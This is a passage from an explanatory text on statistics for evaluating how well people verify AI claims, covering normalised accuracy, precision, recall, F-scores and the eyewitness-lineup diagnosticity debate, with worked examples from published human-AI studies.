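Whether people outperform the AI alone depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the AI is right in the test set. In the 2021 film study, Qu and colleagues concluded that with their aids people outperformed "both unaided users and the system itself". But the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy at 50%, and anyone who does better than chance on such a balanced set outperforms the AI.

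The equation for A − π shows how far the claim would carry over to a better AI. The person does better than the AI alone as long as she catches more errors than she rejects correct claims, which requires

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} < \frac{1-F}{1-H}$$

With both aids, participants accepted 83.1% of the correct claims and 58.9% of the wrong ones (calculated from the yes-rate). The right-hand side is then 0.411 / 0.169 = 2.4, so the break-even point is an AI that is right 71% of the time. With the baseline interface, it is 64%. If people kept answering the same way with an AI more accurate than the break-even point, they would make its results worse. But they might answer differently, since people who know that an AI is good have reason to reject fewer of its claims.

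Participants using the baseline interface still saw the genres that the AI had predicted, so "unaided" means only that they had no explanation. To measure how well people identify genres alone, the researchers would have had to ask them for the genres without showing the prediction.

### People and AI checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared people and AI on a more realistic task. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and asked crowd workers whether each was accurate. A separate AI checker, which searched the web for evidence, judged the same sentences. In this study, "the AI alone" means the checker. Its accuracy is different from the share of Gemini's sentences that were accurate, which is what a person would score by accepting every sentence.

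The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of each sentence's raters. Both human figures are reasonable measures of people alone, and a pair that does better than one person may still do worse than a panel. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so people who admitted they didn't know scored the same as people who guessed wrong.

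Jain and colleagues then combined the checker's verdicts with people's votes. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. When confidence was above 62%, they kept the checker's verdict, and for the remaining 280 sentences they used the people's vote. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the checker on 60.5%. This difference of about 30 right decisions raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

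When people could also see the web evidence the checker had found, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Part of this two-point gain probably came from practice, because the researchers collected these ratings later and the pool of people had been getting better at the task. In a further round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, the combination without evidence reached 90.3%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

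A fairer comparison comes from a round in which separate groups worked at the same time. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals averaged 69.3% without help and 73.3% with the evidence. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the checker was right, but the change from 61.5% to 64.0% where it was wrong was not significant. Also showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% where it was right but made them significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Overall accuracy would not have shown this, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

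Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Jain also led. They used questions about science, long texts, facts and deception, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. On 952 test questions, a vote among people was right 49.9% of the time, the model 68.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. Guessing would have scored below 49.9%, because many questions needed a written answer, which a guesser almost never gets right. The combination's gain over the model was about four questions, and Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between the two would have reached only about 78%.

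The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for questions on which its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But they gained 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 points, not a significant change, on those it had got wrong. A pair can therefore beat both the person alone and the AI alone even though most of its improvement comes from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Measuring whether people catch the AI's mistakes requires looking separately at the questions it got wrong.

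### Normalised accuracy in the film study

Accuracy also depends on how hard the claims are. Someone who gets six out of ten right on confusing plot summaries may be a better judge than someone who gets seven out of ten on easy ones. To allow for this, Qu and colleagues rescaled each worker's accuracy between the lowest and the highest in the group of four who judged the same films. The formula, known as min-max scaling, is

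$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

Averaging the rescaled scores over the 200 sequences gives each interface its normalised accuracy. These are two possible groups of four:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Group 1, normalised | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 2, accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
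| Group 2, normalised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Group 1, the highest and lowest scores differ by two films, so each extra film raises a score by half the scale. In Group 2, they differ by only one film, so one extra film raises a score from zero to perfect.

The method does remove the effect of difficulty that all four workers share. If Group 1 had judged harder films and each worker had got two more wrong, their accuracies would be 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, but their normalised scores would not change.

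The study hardly needed this correction, though, because rotating the interfaces had already spread the hard films evenly among them. Adjusting for difficulty could still make the comparison more precise by removing some random variation, but subtracting the group's average from each worker's accuracy would do that too, without stretching the scale.

### What min-max scaling gets wrong

Normalised accuracy can't separate the difficulty of the films from the skill of the judges. If four excellent judges all do well on hard films, their scores can be the same as those of four average judges on easy films, so the rescaling removes the effect of skill along with the effect of difficulty.

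Each score also depends on who else was in the group. A worker who gets six films right scores 0.5 in Group 1 and 0 in Group 2. If the best worker in Group 1 had got all ten right instead of seven, the two in the middle would have scored 0.2 instead of 0.5 with the same answers.

When all four workers have the same accuracy, the formula divides zero by zero. Qu and colleagues give no rule for this case, which should be rare. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right on each film, a four-way tie would occur in about one or two of the 200 sequences. A researcher would still have to decide whether to drop those sequences or give everyone 0.5.

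A more serious loss is that normalised accuracy has no fixed chance level. On a balanced set, an ordinary accuracy of 50% means that people can't tell correct claims from wrong ones. A normalised accuracy of 50% doesn't mean this, because every group contains a 0 and a 1, so the average over all workers tends to be near 50% however good they are. In the film study, the normalised scores of the four interfaces average exactly 50%, and experts or people guessing at random could have produced the same four scores. The baseline's 45.5% doesn't mean that people did worse than chance, as their ordinary accuracy was 57.7%.

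Min-max scaling also makes small differences look large. Accuracy was 60.4% with highlighted sentences alone and 62.2% with confidence values added. Rescaling changes these to 50.5% and 60.9%, which widens the gap from 1.8 points to 10.4. This matters for the paper's conclusions, because Qu and colleagues report that adding confidence values to the highlighting made a significant difference in normalised accuracy but not in any of their other performance measures.

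Nor does the scaling enlarge all gaps by the same factor. The baseline and the confidence values had the same accuracy, 57.7%, but their normalised scores differ by 2.4 points. A one-film lead counts for more in a group with close scores than in a group with scattered ones, so the method can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two interfaces, X and Y, produce these results on three sequences:

| | Films right with X | Films right with Y | Lowest and highest in the group | X normalised | Y normalised |
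|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 and 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 | | 33% | 67% |

People were right more often with X, but normalised accuracy was twice as high with Y. A group whose workers had similar scores deserves no extra weight. With ten films each, four equally able workers would typically differ by about three films from best to worst through luck alone, so a gap of only one film is mostly a coincidence.

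### Other ways to adjust accuracy

If the aim is to show how far people are above chance, a simpler formula does it. On a balanced set, *chance-corrected accuracy* is

$$\frac{A - 0.5}{0.5} = 2A - 1$$

It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and on a balanced set it equals Youden's J. For the film study it gives:

| Interface | Accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy | Min-max normalised accuracy |
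|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.7% | 15.4% | 45.5% |
| Confidence values | 57.7% | 15.4% | 43.1% |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 20.8% | 50.5% |
| Both | 62.2% | 24.4% | 60.9% |

The correction doubles every difference in accuracy, and a participant's corrected score doesn't depend on how other participants did. The correction doesn't adjust for difficulty, but comparisons between interfaces are still fair when every interface is tested with the same films.

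*Cohen's kappa* extends the idea to sets that aren't balanced. It is a common measure of how well two people's labels agree, and here the truth takes the place of the second person:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \pi Y + (1-\pi)(1-Y)$$

The term *p*<sub>e</sub> is the expected accuracy of someone who says yes at random, but as often as this person does. For the owner of the photo app, with π = 0.6 and Y = 0.75, it is 0.55, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.22. On a balanced set, *p*<sub>e</sub> is always 0.5 and kappa equals J.

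Collot and colleagues advise against kappa when the truth is known, partly because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant in that case. That seems too strong, since J is useful partly because it is zero for someone who guesses. Their better reason is that kappa depends on the base rate and can fall towards zero when one kind of case is rare. If the photo app were right 95% of the time and the owner treated correct and wrong claims exactly as before, her J would still be 0.21, but her kappa would drop from 0.22 to 0.09.

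None of these formulas accounts for difficulty, which is better measured directly. Inkpen and colleagues used difficulty scores, based on how often earlier players of the game had judged each video correctly, to make the stages of their experiment equally hard. Such scores don't depend on who took part in the experiment. Without earlier data, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate each item's difficulty together with the effect of the interface, as Jain and colleagues did for their sentences.

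People can score low on a group of items because many of the claims are wrong, even if the items aren't especially hard to judge. In Qu and colleagues' study of film genres, people were right 39.5% of the time when the predicted genres included Mystery and 61.8% of the time when they didn't. When the predictions included Animation, people were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that some genres have a more varied vocabulary, resemble other genres or are unfamiliar to many people. But they balanced correct and wrong claims within each sequence, not within each genre. Averaged over the four interfaces, participants accepted about 81% of correct claims and 63% of wrong ones. At those rates, they would score about 81% on a genre whose claims were all correct and 37% on one whose claims were all wrong, even if both were equally hard to judge. If the classifier was mostly wrong when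 it predicted Mystery, that could explain much of the gap in accuracy. Comparing recall and the catch rate for each genre would separate the two explanations.

"Normalised accuracy" can refer to any of these calculations or to another rescaling of accuracy, so the lowest score could represent guessing, the worst participant or something else. The group with highlighted sentences, for example, would have a normalised accuracy of 50.5% under min-max scaling and 20.8% under the chance correction, from the same answers. Two papers' figures are comparable only if both used the same formula, so a paper that reports normalised accuracy should also give the formula and the ordinary accuracy.

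## Precision and recall: how far an acceptance can be trusted

Suppose the owner of the photo app sends the finished album to a cousin who never met Anna. The cousin sees only the 15 pictures that the owner accepted, and wants to know how likely a picture in the album is to show Anna. Ten of the 15 do, so the probability is 66.7%, which is the owner's precision (P). The owner's accuracy doesn't measure this, because it also counts her decisions about the other five pictures.

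Recall (H) matters more to a relative who would hate to lose a picture of Anna. The owner's recall was 83.3%, but the user who always agrees has a recall of 100%. High recall is therefore impressive only if the person also rejects wrong claims.

### What checking adds to the base rate

Correct claims that the person accepts make up πH of all claims, and wrong claims that she accepts make up (1 − π)F, so her precision is

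$$P = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

Dividing P by 1 − P gives a simpler form of the same equation:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

The left side is the odds that an accepted claim is correct. The first term on the right is the odds that a claim is correct before anyone checks it, and the person's judgement multiplies those odds by H/F. The app's claims had odds of 12 to 8, or 1.5. The owner's H/F is 0.833 / 0.625 = 1.33, so the odds for a picture in the album are 2, which means two pictures of Anna for every picture of her sister.

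For the always-agree user, H/F is 1 and precision equals the base rate, so a precision figure means little without the base rate. The owner's checking raised the cousin's chances from 60% to 66.7%. With an app that was right 95% of the time, the same owner would have a precision of 96%, one percentage point higher than the always-agree user's.

In the study by Irons and colleagues, where people checked details that a language model had extracted from articles, the cousin's place belongs to whoever uses the checked details later. These estimates follow from the yes-rates and accuracies, again assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

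| Supporting information | Precision (estimate) | Recall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 89% | 91% |
| Three passages | 91% | 84% |
| Language-model explanation | 79% | 98% |

When people had the explanation, about one in five of the details they accepted was wrong, compared with one in nine with the full article and one in eleven with the passages. Although acceptances were most reliable with the passages, people using them rejected about 16% of the correct details.

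### Precision is not the catch rate

Five pictures of the sister got into the album. They are a third of the album (1 − P), but five of the eight pictures of her that the app proposed (F). The owner therefore caught only three of the app's eight mistakes, or 37.5%. The cousin would be badly wrong if she took the precision of 66.7% to mean that the owner catches two thirds of them.

Even researchers can slip here. In the film-genre study, Qu and colleagues report that people had higher precision with both aids than with the baseline interface, and they explain this as "a greater percentage of times they correctly disagreed". But precision leaves out disagreements altogether. The phrase fits either the catch rate or the share of a person's rejections that were right, and the published yes-rate and recall are enough to calculate both:

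| Interface | Precision | Catch rate | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.9% | 34.4% | 64.4% |
| Confidence values | 55.3% | 33.4% | 65.0% |
| Highlighted sentences | 58.1% | 40.6% | 67.0% |
| Both | 59.7% | 41.1% | 70.9% |

The researchers' conclusion holds for the comparison they were making, since people caught more errors with both aids than with the baseline, by about seven points. But precision is not evidence for that conclusion, and it would mislead elsewhere in the table. When confidence values were added to the highlighted sentences, precision rose by 1.6 points, mostly because people accepted about 31 more correct claims in every 1,000. They accepted only about five fewer wrong ones.

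The same mix-up probably explains a sentence in the paper's conclusion, which puts the "false positives" that participants still accepted in the best case at about 40%. With both aids, 40.3% of participants' acceptances were of wrong claims, but they accepted 58.9% of the wrong claims. A reader who took the sentence literally would think that participants caught about six errors in ten, when they caught about four.

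### Three people with different standards

Precision also depends on how readily a person says yes. Suppose three people each judge the same 200 claims, 100 correct and 100 wrong:

| Person | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84 | 50 | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Moderate | 69 | 31 | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Strict | 50 | 16 | 33% | 67% | 76% |

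The strict person's precision is 13 points higher than the lenient person's, but their recall is only 50%, compared with 84%. Their accuracies are almost the same. In signal detection theory, all three people are equally good at telling correct claims from wrong ones and differ only in how much evidence they want before saying yes.

Precision rises when a person becomes stricter because she first stops accepting the claims she is least sure of, and a disproportionate share of those are wrong. Between the lenient and the strict person, H falls by 40% but F falls by 68%, so H/F goes up. A designer could therefore raise users' precision just by making them nervous, for example with a warning that the AI is unreliable. In the album example, a smaller share of the pictures the cousin receives would be wrong, but the owner would have thrown out many more pictures of Anna.

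### Higher precision with more errors accepted

Precision can rise even when more wrong claims get through. Suppose a fourth person judges the same 200 claims and accepts 50 correct and 30 wrong ones, a precision of 62.5%. With a new interface, she accepts 90 correct and 40 wrong ones. Her precision rises to 69.2%, but she accepts ten more wrong claims than before, and her catch rate falls from 70% to 60%.

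This happens whenever H grows by a larger factor than F. Here H rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and F from 0.3 to 0.4, so H/F rose from 1.67 to 2.25.

With the new interface, she makes 150 right decisions instead of 120, and the cousin can trust any single picture more. But if the claims were drug doses and each wrong one could harm a patient, the number of wrong claims accepted would matter more than their share of the acceptances, so the new interface would be worse.

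### F-scores

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the two. (The F in the name has nothing to do with the false acceptance rate.) In the notation of the four-cell table,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PH}{P+H} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

The *F0.5 score* gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PH}{0.25P+H} = \frac{1.25a}{1.25a+b+0.25c}$$

In its denominator, one wrong claim that the person accepts (*b*) counts as much as four correct claims that she rejects (*c*). This suits cases where accepting a wrong claim does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

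Neither formula contains *d*, the wrong claims that the person rejects. This can produce odd rankings:

| Person | Accuracy | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, 20 photos | 65% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Always-agree user, 20 photos | 60% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Lenient, 200 claims | 67% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Moderate, 200 claims | 69% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Strict, 200 claims | 67% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Always-agree user, 200 claims | 50% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

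By F1, the always-agree user scores slightly higher than the owner and much higher than the strict person, who caught 84 errors. By F0.5, the always-agree user comes last in both sets because her wrong acceptances count more heavily, but errors caught still don't count towards anyone's score. If the experimenter added 100 obviously wrong claims and the moderate person rejected them all, her catch rate would rise from 69% to 84.5% and her accuracy from 69% to 79%, but her precision, recall and F-scores would not change.

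Ignoring *d* makes sense in web search, where F-scores are common, because a search engine correctly leaves out an enormous number of irrelevant documents and it doesn't matter how many. *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) gives fraud detection as another example, because the number of unflagged legitimate payments can be huge. But *d* matters when a person checks an AI, because rejecting wrong claims is as much a part of the task as accepting correct ones.

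*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) discusses the defence of the score that anyone who knows the total numbers of correct and wrong claims can work out *d* from the other counts. This is true, but the reader needs precision and recall separately, and a paper that reports only F1 combines them into one number.

F1 also depends on which reply counts as positive. If rejecting a wrong claim counts as positive, the owner's F1 drops from 0.74 to 0.46 and the always-agree user's drops from 0.75 to zero. This version measures how well people catch errors, but it doesn't count the correct claims they accept.

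### People who never say yes

Precision is undefined for a person who rejects everything, because the formula divides zero by zero. This is more likely in short tests. Someone who answers like the strict person would reject all ten claims in about 1.3% of balanced ten-claim sequences, or two or three sequences per interface in a study with 200 for each.

Precision is undefined for sequences in which the person accepts nothing, and none of the obvious ways to handle them is neutral. Dropping them removes some of the most cautious behaviour from the average. Scoring them as 0% treats the person as if all her acceptances had been wrong, and scoring them as 100% as if all had been right. F1 calculated directly from the counts avoids this problem, because it is zero for these sequences as long as at least one claim is correct.

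### Averaging people or pooling their acceptances

Suppose two people judge the same ten claims, of which five are correct. One accepts only two claims, both correct, and has a precision of 100%. The other accepts all ten and has a precision of 50%. Their average precision is 75%, but together they accepted twelve claims, of which seven were correct, so their pooled precision is 58%.

A cousin who received every claim the two checkers accepted would want the pooled precision, which is the chance that a claim picked at random from that set is right. The average of the two checkers' precisions summarises how the checkers performed individually.

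In the film study, averaged precision was higher than pooled precision under all four interfaces, though only by about a tenth of a point with confidence values alone. This can only happen if sequences with fewer acceptances tended to have higher precision. Part of the reason is that a worker who accepts all ten films in a balanced sequence has a precision of exactly 50%. The choice of average also affects the size of the improvement, since averaged precision rose by 3.8 points from the baseline to both aids, while pooled precision rose by 3.3.

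### Scoring people who judge a question-answering system

*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) was an early study that calculated these measures for users as well as for the AI. The researchers showed 40 people 25 questions, each with an answer and the Wikipedia sentences meant to explain it. Participants said whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded 12% of the responses because the participant already knew the answer or had taken less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes.

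Each participant saw the output of one of four sources: an existing model, two modified models or a set of human-annotated correct answers. One modified model first selected the relevant sentences and then answered from those alone. The other was penalised in training when its answer and explanation didn't belong together.

Schuff and colleagues paid special attention to how often users accepted wrong answers, because this can be dangerous where safety is at stake. Compared with the existing model, these mistakes fell by 9.3% with the sentence-selecting model and by 6.4% with the penalised one. But correct judgements rose more with the penalised model, by 10.8% compared with 9.2% for the sentence-selecting one.

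Which model looks best therefore depends on the measure. Users had the highest precision and accepted the fewest wrong answers with the sentence-selecting model, but their recall and F1 were highest with the penalised model. A developer who cared most about keeping users from accepting wrong answers would have picked the wrong model if they had chosen by F1.

These rankings are fragile because each source had only about ten people. Precision is also hard to compare between groups because the models got different numbers of questions right, so each group had a different base rate of correct answers. In the extreme case, the human-annotated answers were all correct, so even a participant who judged them at random would have had a precision of 100%.

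The F1 in the paper's title measures the models' answers, not the users' performance. The higher a model's F1, the more wrong answers its users accepted. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, and the researchers compared many pairs of measures, so one perfect match between rankings could easily be luck. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better-scoring AI is easier to check.

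### The dispute over police lineups

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have argued for years about the ratio H/F. In their experiments, people watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup of one suspect and several *fillers*, who are known to be innocent. The suspect is the culprit for some witnesses and innocent for others. The witness sees all the faces together in a simultaneous lineup and one at a time in a sequential lineup, where her first identification is usually the one that counts.

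Here H is the share of lineups containing the culprit in which the witness picks him. F is the share of lineups without him in which she picks the innocent suspect. Researchers call H/F the *diagnosticity ratio*, and for a long time they used it to decide which procedure was better. A 2011 review of earlier experiments found these averages:

| Lineup | Culprit identified (H) | Innocent suspect identified (F) | H/F | Precision if half the suspects are guilty |
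|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 52% | 28% | 1.86 | 65% |
| Sequential | 44% | 15% | 2.93 | 75% |

Sequential lineups seemed clearly better, and researchers persuaded many police forces to use them. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some form of the procedure, as did Canada and the United Kingdom.

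The two rows differ in the same way as the lenient and the strict person above. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, pointed out that witnesses who become more cautious raise the ratio without getting better at recognising the culprit. In older data that they reanalysed, counting only identifications made with at least 90% confidence gives a ratio of about 43, but at that level witnesses identified the culprit in only 9% of the lineups that contained him. Maximising the ratio would therefore produce witnesses who hardly ever identified anybody.

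Mickes and colleagues compared the procedures with *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curves, which plot H against F as the confidence required for an identification varies. A procedure with a higher curve is better because it produces more correct identifications at the same rate of false ones. In three experiments with almost 1,800 people, the simultaneous lineup did slightly better each time, but the difference was significant in only one.

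One of the online experiments shows how the ratio of correct to false identifications could have misled researchers. If witnesses had needed only 10% confidence to identify someone in a simultaneous lineup but 60% in a sequential one, the sequential lineup would have had the higher ratio, 6.4 against 5.4, with 36% correct identifications and 5.6% false ones. But if the simultaneous lineup had required 70% confidence, it would have produced 43% correct identifications with almost the same rate of false ones, 5.7%.

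Wells and colleagues (2015) objected to the new method in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information that is critical*. A witness can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody, and they argued that the curves treat the last two outcomes alike, though each can be evidence that the suspect is innocent. They also argued that the curves don't measure how well a witness's memory separates the culprit from other people. Defenders replied in *ROC analysis measures objective discriminability* that policymakers need to know which procedure better sorts guilty from innocent suspects, regardless of what happens in memory. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, sided with the defenders and judged several of the criticisms false or irrelevant.

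Kaesler and colleagues tried to measure memory itself by fitting a separate statistical model to each procedure. Across old and new experiments, they found that sequential lineups made witnesses more cautious but made little or no difference to how well they remembered the culprit, although the researchers could have missed a small effect. The diagnosticity ratio mixes memory with caution, so they go too far when they describe it as simply a measure of response bias. At the same rate of false identifications, a witness with a better memory would have a higher ratio.

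The evidence that sequential lineups make witnesses more cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make witnesses less able to recognise the culprit. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) notes that laboratory studies don't always find an advantage for simultaneous lineups, but that every significant difference so far has favoured them. It also treats the chance that a particular identification is correct as a separate kind of accuracy. A juror who hears that a witness picked out the defendant needs to know that chance. It depends on how cautious the witness was and how often the police put guilty people in lineups.

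## Reading accuracy, yes-rate and precision together

Most studies report several of these measures, and the reader has to work out from them how people judged the correct claims and how they judged the wrong ones. This is easier because the measures overlap. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) lists 22 measures that all come from the same table of four counts.

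For the owner of the photo app, those counts were 10, 5, 2 and 3. A reader who knows that the app made twelve correct claims and eight wrong ones needs only how many correct claims and how many wrong claims she accepted, and can find the other two counts by subtraction. So at a known base rate, all the measures together contain two independent pieces of information.

### Getting recall and false acceptances from accuracy and yes-rate

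Accuracy and yes-rate are a convenient pair to start from. The formulas for them are

$$Y = \pi H + (1-\pi)F, \qquad A = \pi H + (1-\pi) - (1-\pi)F$$

Adding the two equations removes F, and subtracting the second from the first removes H:

$$A + Y = 2\pi H + 1 - \pi, \qquad Y - A = 2(1-\pi)F - (1-\pi)$$

Rearranging these, and using P = πH/Y, gives

$$H = \frac{A + Y - 1 + \pi}{2\pi}, \qquad F = \frac{Y - A + 1 - \pi}{2(1-\pi)}, \qquad P = \frac{A + Y - 1 + \pi}{2Y}$$

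The formula for F is a rearranged version of the one that produced the estimates for the study of extracted details. For the owner, with A = 0.65, Y = 0.75 and π = 0.6, the three formulas give 1.0/1.2 = 83.3%, 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and 1.0/1.5 = 66.7%, which match the original table.

On a balanced set they are simple enough for mental arithmetic:

$$H = A + Y - 0.5, \qquad F = Y - A + 0.5$$

Precision and yes-rate also determine H and F, since H = PY/π and F = (1 − P)Y/(1 − π). Precision and accuracy usually do too, but not when precision is exactly 50%. On a balanced set, the coin-flipper and the always-agree user both have 50% accuracy and 50% precision, although the coin-flipper accepts half of the wrong claims and the always-agree user accepts all of them. When precision is close to 50%, small rounding errors in the published figures can cause large errors in H and F.

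If a paper doesn't give the base rate, three measures are enough to recover it:

$$\pi = 1 - A + Y(2P - 1)$$

For the owner, this is 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.60.

### Impossible combinations

H and F can't be below 0% or above 100%, so some combinations of accuracy and yes-rate can't occur. The possible range is

$$|Y + \pi - 1| \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |Y - \pi|$$

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates this range for an AI that is right 66.7% of the time. People who follow 66.7% of its recommendations could be right anywhere from 33.3% of the time, if every recommendation they reject is correct, to 100% of the time, if every one they reject is wrong. Both figures match the formula.

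For people who follow 90% of the recommendations, the paper gives an accuracy range of 43.3% to 77.7%. Neither limit is possible, because the lower one makes F 120% and the upper one makes H 101%. The correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%. Accuracy can't fall below 56.7% because someone who rejects only 10% of the recommendations must still follow a correct one in at least that share of cases. The paper is still right that the range narrows as people agree with nearly everything.

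### What a change in accuracy and yes-rate means

Experimenters usually want to know what an interface changed. If two groups judge claims with the same base rate, the differences between them are

$$\Delta H = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta Y}{2\pi}, \qquad \Delta F = \frac{\Delta Y - \Delta A}{2(1-\pi)}$$

People therefore accept fewer wrong claims exactly when ΔA is greater than ΔY, with falls counted as negative. For example, if accuracy falls by one point and the yes-rate falls by five, ΔA (−1) is greater than ΔY (−5), so F goes down.

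This is because accepting a correct claim adds one to both the yeses and the right decisions, so it cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other. Only wrong claims affect the difference, since accepting one adds a yes and rejecting one adds a right decision.

The rule fails if the base rate changes too. If the photo app improved from 60% to 80% correct and the owner accepted the same shares of correct and wrong claims as before, her accuracy would rise by nine points and her yes-rate by four. ΔA would be greater than ΔY, yet she would still accept 62.5% of the wrong claims.

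These are the main patterns on a balanced set. Everyone starts with 60% accuracy and a 60% yes-rate, which means a recall of 70% and a false acceptance rate of 50%.

| Change | New accuracy | New yes-rate | New H | New F | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate up, accuracy flat | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% | Accepted more of both kinds of claim |
| Yes-rate down, accuracy flat | 60% | 50% | 60% | 40% | Accepted fewer of both |
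| Accuracy up, yes-rate flat | 65% | 60% | 75% | 45% | Accepted more correct claims and fewer wrong ones |
| Accuracy up, yes-rate down by less | 65% | 57% | 72% | 42% | Accepted more correct claims and fewer wrong ones |
| Accuracy up, yes-rate down by more | 65% | 50% | 65% | 35% | Accepted fewer of both, especially wrong ones |
| Both up, accuracy by more | 65% | 62% | 77% | 47% | Accepted more correct claims and fewer wrong ones |
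| Both up, yes-rate by more | 65% | 70% | 85% | 55% | Accepted more of both, especially correct ones |

If accuracy rises and the yes-rate falls, people may therefore be accepting more correct claims or fewer. If both rise, people may be catching more errors or fewer. Comparing the sizes of the two changes shows which is happening.

### Catching more errors and discriminating better

In the second row of the table, people catch 60% of the errors instead of 50%, but they also reject ten more of every 100 correct claims. H − F stays at 20 points, so by that measure they are no better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. In the last row, H − F rises from 20 to 30 points, so they are better at this, but they catch only 45% of the errors. In either case, a company could advertise better checking by reporting only the number that improved.

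*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance requires people to avoid both by telling correct advice from incorrect advice. By that definition, the people in the second row have only replaced some over-reliance with an equal amount of under-reliance. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more harm than a wrong rejection.

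*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures what people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely and what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. It compares each person with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but chooses the cases where doing so is most likely to help.

A simplified version of the framework works for verification tasks. Suppose a person judges 50 correct and 50 wrong claims, and accepts 45 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones. She makes 30 mistakes. Anyone who says yes 70 times must accept at least 20 wrong claims, so 20 of her mistakes come from saying yes too often. The other ten come from accepting five wrong claims in place of five correct ones. This version is harsher than the framework because it assumes the ideal person knows every answer, while the framework's ideal person has only the available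 evidence.

### What changed in the film study

In the 2021 film-genre study by Qu and colleagues, every interface had the same films and an even split of correct and wrong claims, so the rule for changes applies directly. These are the differences between interfaces in percentage points, with the last two columns calculated from accuracy and yes-rate:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted |
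|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to confidence values | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Baseline to highlighted sentences | +2.7 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −6.3 |
| Baseline to both | +4.5 | −2.3 | +2.2 | −6.8 |
| Confidence values to both | +4.5 | −3.3 | +1.2 | −7.8 |
| Highlighted sentences to both | +1.8 | +1.3 | +3.1 | −0.5 |

F fell from 65.6% at baseline to 58.8% with both aids, so people caught more errors. (Calculating the second figure from recall instead of accuracy gives 58.9%, because the published figures are rounded.) Recall also rose by about two points, so people discriminated better between right and wrong claims, but they still accepted nearly six in ten wrong ones.

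The simplified split of mistakes shows a similar pattern. With the baseline interface, people made about 42 mistakes per 100 claims, of which 23 came from saying yes too often and 19 from accepting the wrong claims. With both aids, the figures were 21 and 17.

Highlighting seems to account for most of the drop in wrong claims accepted. F fell by six to eight points whenever the researchers added highlighting, with or without confidence values. People also accepted more correct claims when the researchers added confidence values to the highlighting, but this may be chance, because confidence values alone had little such effect and recall didn't differ significantly between the interfaces.

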